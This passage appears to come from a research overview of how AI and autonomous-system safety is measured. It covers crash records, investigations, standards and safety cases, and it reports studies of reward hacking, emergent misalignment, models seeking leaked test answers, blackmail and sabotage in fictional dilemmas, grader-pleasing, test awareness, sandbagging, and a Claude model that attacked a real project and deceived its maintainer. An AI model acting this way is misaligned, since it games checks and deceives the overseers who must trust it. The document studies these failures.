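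In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave a group of mostly Chinese models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui removed the finished solutions and cut off the network so that cheating couldn't succeed. Nearly every model still looked for a copy of the answer on at least some tasks, mainly the hardest. Because Gui deliberately chose difficult tasks, the results provide little evidence of how often the models do this in everyday work, but they do show that closing a loophole in a test doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to look for one.

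### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

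In a control experiment, the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the wider misconduct didn't appear, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model trained on examples in which the assistant deceived its user had apparently learned something broader.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The model's internal activity before the narrow training could also help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence where narrow training damages its behaviour, although such a prediction doesn't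 establish the cause.

The same thing can happen when nobody is trying to teach misconduct. Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior in casual chats but not in more complex tasks, so testing only the chats would have missed the remaining problem.

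One partial remedy, "inoculation prompting", resembles Betley and colleagues' control experiment. Developers tell the model during training that hacking the reward is acceptable. The model still learns the hack, but as permitted behavior, and it shows less of the other misconduct. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that how it works is poorly understood.

### Does alignment training carry over?

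If training on a few thousand bad examples can make a model behave worse more widely, training on good examples may make it behave better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its behaviour in three fictional dilemmas, in which an AI agent has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail dilemma, the agent is about to be shut down and discovers from emails that the engineer responsible is having an affair.

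Researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. They also tried very different examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice.

| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
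| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training directly on cases like the test eventually worked about as well on the test as training on advice. But direct training didn't improve the results of separate automated audits, which search for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that direct training is risky because it removes the warning sign without doing much about the problem.

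Not all sufficiently different training data will work. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. Good reasons in the answers seem to matter at least as much as the change of setting. The audits cover a finite list of failures, and most of the experiments used small or medium-sized Claude models.

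In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before giving them alignment training. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values even when their alignment training was identical. This is another example of underspecification, but here the developers chose the factor that determined the outcome, whereas in D'Amour and colleagues' work it was the random seed.

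*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for training against tests. AI agents searched for training methods that would improve several safety benchmarks at once, for ten kinds of failure including deception and flattery. The strongest methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in separate audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Aiming at several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed with a narrow trick, though the experiment didn't test that explanation separately. Existing benchmarks also measure these failures fairly well.

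The view from inside Anthropic was still cautious by December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement, not a measured rate, but it is compatible with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tried many data sets and reported that the obvious ones did badly, and Chen and colleagues selected their best methods through a search. Both results show that alignment training can carry over, but Lindsey's remark concerns what usually happens, which is the greater worry for a developer who has just finished one training run.

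### Faulty specification or faulty generalisation?

When a model misbehaves, developers need to know whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, or rewarded only good behaviour but the model generalised from it incorrectly. The first problem is a fault in the specification and requires a better reward. A better reward may not fix the second, a fault in generalisation, because the old reward was already correct in every training case.

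To tell a faulty reward from faulty generalisation, someone has to find out how the training signal scored the behaviour, or would have scored it. This is easy in CoinRun, where running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was correct and the generalisation was at fault. In a case at OpenAI, the reward was at fault. Several of the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and according to Rogero, the company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins.

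Whether a failure comes from a faulty specification sometimes depends on what counts as the specification. Rogero also describes networks that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where it was common, and that did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but the label on each scan could be correct, and in that sense nothing was wrong with the reward. For engineers who treat the data as the requirements, the choice of hospitals is part of the specification, so the specification was faulty. The same argument applies to the position of the coin.

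Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why a model resorted to blackmail. Training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, the conduct might have been a bad generalisation from some other part of training, or safety training might never have covered agents with tools, so that the model behaved like the AI characters in its training text. They favour the third. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training text reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, and further reinforcement learning also improved conduct. The reinforcement learning result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and so can't rule out that training for other skills contributed to the misconduct.

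All of this evidence comes from people who could inspect or repeat the training. It is harder for an outsider who sees only a model's behaviour to identify the cause. Gui argues that models search for leaked answers because their training environments leaked answers and rewarded finding them. That is plausible, but a model whose environments never leaked anything and simply rewarded persistence might also search everywhere when it got stuck. Both models would produce the same record in Gui's tests, yet the first model's developer should repair the environments, while the second's should add training on when to stop.

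Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Someone who had seen only the second result could have taken it for honesty. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

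A better experiment changes what the model believes about the scoring and checks whether its behaviour changes too. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Rogero summarises, researchers trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users preferred, what developers preferred and what the grading program would reward, then tested them when these conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as its training progressed. Ordinary tests would have missed this wherever the grader rewarded what the user wanted.

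## Records and investigations of deployed systems

Operating records come from real use, which tests before release can only imitate. But companies and private drivers report crashes differently, and a crash count is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads. Investigators also reconstruct individual failures in detail, because a crash rate doesn't explain why a particular crash happened.

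### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the most useful public record of any driverless fleet, because it publishes its mileage and its competitors mostly don't. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers did. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

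In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over more than 220 million miles. Its safety data page now covers 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences on that page:

| Crashes causing | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
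| An airbag to deploy in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could be high enough to produce about nine over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the company counts them whether its car was in front or behind.

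The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They counted only crashes that someone would plausibly have reported to the police.

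| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is far too small to support any conclusion. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction in San Francisco could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

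### Which crashes count

Since 2021, the regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until it changed the rules in June 2025, the requirement covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. People rarely report such minor incidents. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

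Teoh and colleagues merged duplicate reports and removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. That reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 736 crashes with usable descriptions. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. For Waymo's driverless cars, the answer makes an enormous difference:

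| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Simply dividing Waymo's reports by its miles would therefore make its cars look much worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, which counts doubtful cases against Waymo.

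The coding is still a judgement, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it in discussion. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they coded as reportable and 16% of the others. They take this as a sign that their estimate is cautious. I'm less sure, because those percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 coded as possibly reportable. However, police may take more interest in a driverless car, and increasing Waymo's count by the same proportion would only change the 68% reduction to about 64%.

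### Which drivers to compare with

Researchers compare the crash rate of self-driving cars with a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. A national average is a poor benchmark because crash rates vary between cities. Waymo (2026) found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

The choice of human benchmark matters even within one city. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Part of the gap exists because only Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Without it, Waymo's figure is about 4.6. Much of the rest probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and dense areas tend to have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland.

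Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the risk on the streets its cars use, but it depends on a model of how risk varies across the city. Waymo uses it to calculate a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' figures give a 76% reduction, based on only five crashes. A reduction therefore seems well supported, but its size depends on the method.

The benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder to make, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the average driver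 doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe".

### What the comparisons leave out

Neither comparison covers freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS data happened. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study period, and the company says it still has too few freeway miles to compare. A good record on city streets may not carry over to freeways. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The comparisons also don't cover snow, because the cities in the data get hardly any.

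Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars driving with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that trigger them have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good reply, because empty seats can't explain a fall in violent crashes.

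Crashes per mile also can't be used alone to determine whether robotaxis will reduce a city's total injuries, because that depends on which trips they replace. At Waymo's injury rate, a robotaxi could drive five miles for each mile a person would have driven and still cause fewer injury crashes. If its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, nearly every mile adds risk. Waymo says it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but this doesn't account for which trips those miles replace.

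The figures also combine many versions of the software. About four-fifths of Waymo's miles were driven after January 2025, so the average mostly describes recent versions, but a fault introduced last month would hardly affect it. Waymo says this is why it relies on separate checks before each release.

Outsiders usually can't calculate a crash rate for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for people, driverless cars compare better with people on intersection crashes than on crashes overall. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

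### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant comparison. The IIHS data contain no fatal crash involving a driverless car. That is weak evidence, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles.

In the undated essay *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called the company's claims to be saving lives "hype". Koopman estimated that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver, which would take about 20 years at 50,000 rides a week. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the same distance takes under a year and a half. Koopman also warned that software updates can introduce new defects, and that warning has held up better than the 20-year estimate.

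In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the streets studied, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had at most three, because only three of its crashes caused serious injury or death, unless there were others for which police reports are missing. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes and a 2% chance of one or none. One or none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that they are less prone to fatal crashes, while three could easily be luck. This is only a rough guide, because the Waymo figures cover a different mix of streets and years.

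Questions of fault make such small numbers harder to interpret. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports, citing police, that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparisons ignore fault, so they would include a crash like this in Waymo's total wherever they apply. That is fair as long as the benchmark follows the same rule, but one such death could change the apparent fatality rate a lot.

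Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

### Passing stopped school buses

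US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. "Never pass a bus showing these signals" is a safety property in the formal sense, and one video can prove a violation. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that Waymo's cars were breaking this rule. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

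In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for a software defect that could cause a car to pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). A software recall can simply mean an update, and Waymo said it had already installed this one on every affected car by November 17. The slowing or stopping suggests that at least some of the cars detected the bus and then wrongly decided to continue, although the public accounts don't establish the cause.

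On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. The query, which is not a finding against the company, will also examine what caused the later incidents.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. A later change may have worked, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and an authority to act on it, and few school buses run for much of the summer.

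"Most incidents" is also less informative than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden. Waymo was driving far more by 2026, so its cars could have broken the rule less often per encounter and still committed more violations overall. To find out whether they did, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. But the update was supposed to stop the violations, and it clearly didn't stop all of them.

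These violations don't contradict the crash figures. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If each illegal pass had a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, the 25 passes in Austin and Atlanta would add 0.025 expected collisions, while Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. The violations would barely matter under a definition of safety based on total risk, but they would count as a failure under one that also requires cars to obey traffic law. Crash data alone couldn't have revealed the problem before a car hit somebody.

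### Uber in Tempe: a missing hazard

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away, and it could have stopped in under 30 metres. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians outside crossings. The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown somebody walking across the road.

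The wrong labels affected the car's prediction of where the object would go. The car treated objects labeled "other" as stationary, and at one point it predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the lane next to the car's.

Uber's software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also set the car's built-in Volvo emergency brake to be disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

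People cross roads away from crossings every day, so engineers could have foreseen this without millions of test miles. They could have found the gap through a hazard analysis, by asking where pedestrians walk. They could also have asked who would brake during the one-second delay. Uber treated needless braking as a hazard, but its safeguard against that made another hazard worse.

### Cruise in San Francisco: an unsafe fallback

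On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw them into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. According to their January 2024 report, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when a person is under the car.

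The safe fallback depends on what has happened, and the Cruise car chose its fallback after misclassifying the crash. Requiring the car to stay where it is after any collision unless it can rule out a person nearby would have been safer here, but would also leave more cars blocking the road. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions.

In 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the San Francisco crash fully. Researchers use the same reporting system to calculate Waymo's crash rates, so their results also depend on companies describing crashes honestly. Cruise's crash rate can't be calculated from public data because the company didn't publish the necessary mileage. Teoh and colleagues note that the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes.

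### The Epic sepsis model: validation that didn't carry over

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

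The Michigan team measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a typical alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to investigate about eight patients to find one case.

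Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would help a hospital trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't explain the drop in the area under the curve from at least 0.76 to 0.63, because that measure doesn't depend on the threshold.

Some of the drop may come from differences between hospitals' patients, which is distribution shift in the usual sense. Some may come from different definitions of sepsis, because Epic identified it from billing codes while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed. A hospital that bought the model based on Epic's figures would have expected far better warnings than the Michigan patients got. It could have discovered the gap by running the model on its own patients before showing doctors any alerts.

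### The UK AI Security Institute's test incident

When a language model causes an incident, investigators can come close to replaying it with one fact changed. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the institute says that no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make the attacks less frequent. Yet when the researchers separately asked the model about such conduct, it often described the conduct as harmful. A test that only asked the model to judge the conduct would therefore have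 produced reassuring answers. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to trust.

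## Standards, safety cases and expert judgement

Proofs, tests and crash records all leave gaps, so somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence about a system is good enough. Standards specify what developers should do and record. A safety case is an argument from the results of that work to a conclusion about one system's safety, and experts decide whether the argument holds.

### What the older standards assume about requirements

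IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its 2010 edition gives each safety function one of four integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the highest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Testing can rarely demonstrate such a low failure rate for software, so the standard prescribes methods for writing and checking the code, with stricter methods at higher levels. These methods all start from a written specification of what the software must do. The standard also grades individual techniques, and rates the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at the top three levels.

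ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers score each dangerous event for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means drivers can hardly control it). The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the scores gives the same answer. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. If ghost braking could kill someone on roads that the car uses on most trips, and few drivers could prevent the collision, it would score 3 + 4 + 3, which is level D. If between 90% and 99% of drivers could brake for a pedestrian whom the system had missed, that hazard would score 3 + 4 + 2, which is level C.

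However, ISO 26262 deals with hazards that come from malfunctions. SMIRK's detector can miss a pedestrian even when the camera works, the code has no bugs and the computer runs the network without error.

DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software, requires developers to meet a set of objectives (71 for the most critical software) rather than a failure rate. Many of these objectives concern tracing system requirements through detailed requirements to code, and this tracing breaks down at a learned component. All three standards rely on developers writing requirements detailed enough to program from.

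### How newer documents respond

| Document | Kind and date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing has malfunctioned |
| UL 4600 | Standard, third edition 2023 | A safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Three classes of AI technology, according to how far existing safety standards can cover them |
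| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification, 2024 | Rules for AI in road vehicles, including its data sets |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance | Concept paper, second issue 2024, and proposed specifications, November 2025 | Steps for assuring the data and the training, alongside the usual steps for software |

These documents differ in authority. A technical report contains no requirements, and ISO must either convert a provisional specification into a full standard within six years or withdraw it. EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not AI that acts on its own. Committees were also revising the older standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, in 2025.

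ISO 21448 makes the largest conceptual change by sorting situations according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If SMIRK's developers discover that the detector misses people at the edge of the frame, that hazardous situation becomes known, and they can retrain the detector or fit a wider camera. The standard also requires them to search for unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. This describes the problem better than ISO 26262 does, but nobody can directly measure how many unknown situations remain. Developers have to estimate the risk from testing, which is least likely to reach the rarest situations.

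The National Academies committee describes UL 4600 as requiring evidence and logical reasoning behind every safety claim. The standard doesn't prescribe one set of methods, which suits a technology whose methods change quickly, but this also makes the result depend heavily on whoever checks the reasoning.

### A safety case for the brake

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. A reason to doubt any of these parts is called a defeater.

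In a short safety case for SMIRK, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe on the simulated country road its makers designed it for.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team found every serious hazard | A workshop, which identified missed pedestrians and ghost braking | A hazard that nobody thought of, such as the car driving off again with someone still in front of it |
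| Braking when a collision is four seconds away prevents serious harm | 25 simulated encounters | Pedestrians who come into range too late. The car hit two of the 25 |
| The images represent the road and the people on it | A matrix linking twelve requirements on the detector to requirements on the data | A pedestrian unlike the simulator's eight figures |
| The detector is accurate enough | 3.2% missed within 50 metres on fresh images, against a limit of 7% | Misses that come in long runs, for example at the edge of the frame |
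| The ordinary code does what its requirements state | Tests, and perhaps a machine-checked proof | A processor that behaves differently from the one in the proof |
| SMIRK rejects images unlike its training data | False alarms within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23 | An unfamiliar object that the second network reconstructs well |

The two collisions already defeat the second sub-claim as it stands. SMIRK's makers could lower the top speed or make the system brake earlier, but either change would probably cause more ghost braking. They could also weaken the claim to fewer collisions than an unaided driver would have, and then look for evidence about unaided drivers. As the table shows, a good accuracy figure for the detector doesn't help with any of this.

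Doubts also add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims and is certain that together they establish the top claim. Confidence in the top claim could still be as low as 70%, because each 5% doubt might concern a different situation.

Borg and colleagues' published case for SMIRK is much longer and covers only the learned component. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The last four match the stages in the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, two of whom later helped write AMLAS. Each stage produces documents and part of the argument. If verification fails, the team returns to the data or the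 training.

AMLAS makes it harder to forget a step, but developers still have to decide how much data is enough and which error rate is tolerable. As a check on such decisions, the National Academies committee suggests that a separate team verify the system with data it collects itself, and that several teams write the requirements independently. Agreement between the teams' lists is a sign that the requirements are sound, though a weaker one if the teams all trained at the same company.

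### Looking for reasons to believe

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson's more basic objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to other evidence. An author who wants to show that SMIRK detects children will stop after finding that it detects 99.4% of them within 80 metres. Someone trying to show that SMIRK is dangerous would look for where it fails, and would find that it misses one pedestrian in six at the edge of the frame.

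In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the danger and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby keep the safety case but build this opposition into it. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, authors and reviewers record every defeater they can find, then either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers may also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system isn't safe enough. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

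This is a good reply to the complaint about bias, as long as the people raising doubts have some independence and someone has the power to delay the release. It doesn't help with doubts that nobody thinks of. People can also disagree about which doubts are credible, and a company in a hurry will tend to find fewer credible.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The case concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm this way. Write $S$ for stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and $A$ for sufficient situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. The argument has two premises:

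$$\text{severe harm} \Rightarrow (S \land A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and that the model lacks at least one of them. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind does not have to show that its aims are good. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own threat analysis, and the second by testing the model on tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

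*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case using Assurance 2.0. The six reviewers were affiliated with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Following Leveson, the reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy.

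They praised the case for being unusually explicit, and then found a good deal of it unclear:

- **Purpose:** they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- **Severe harm:** the case doesn't define it. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.
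- **The system:** "the model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards.
- **The setting:** "internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- **Other causes of harm:** the case doesn't settle whether it covers mistakes, or people misusing a model that is also scheming.

They also asked how long the conclusion would stay true. The safety argument depends partly on the model lacking situational awareness, but the developer is working to increase that ability because it makes the model more useful.

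The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike crash counts as a counterexample. Unlike an accidental fault, a scheming model might need some stealth to get a harmful change accepted, but the CrowdStrike case gives little reason to think it would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

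On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. One reason for the weaker support is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and that a model without it fails the tests 90% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failed test raises the probability that the ability is absent from 50% to 90%. If sandbagging made such a model fail 60% of the time, a failed test would raise the probability only to 60%. The reviewers declined to publish such numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective.

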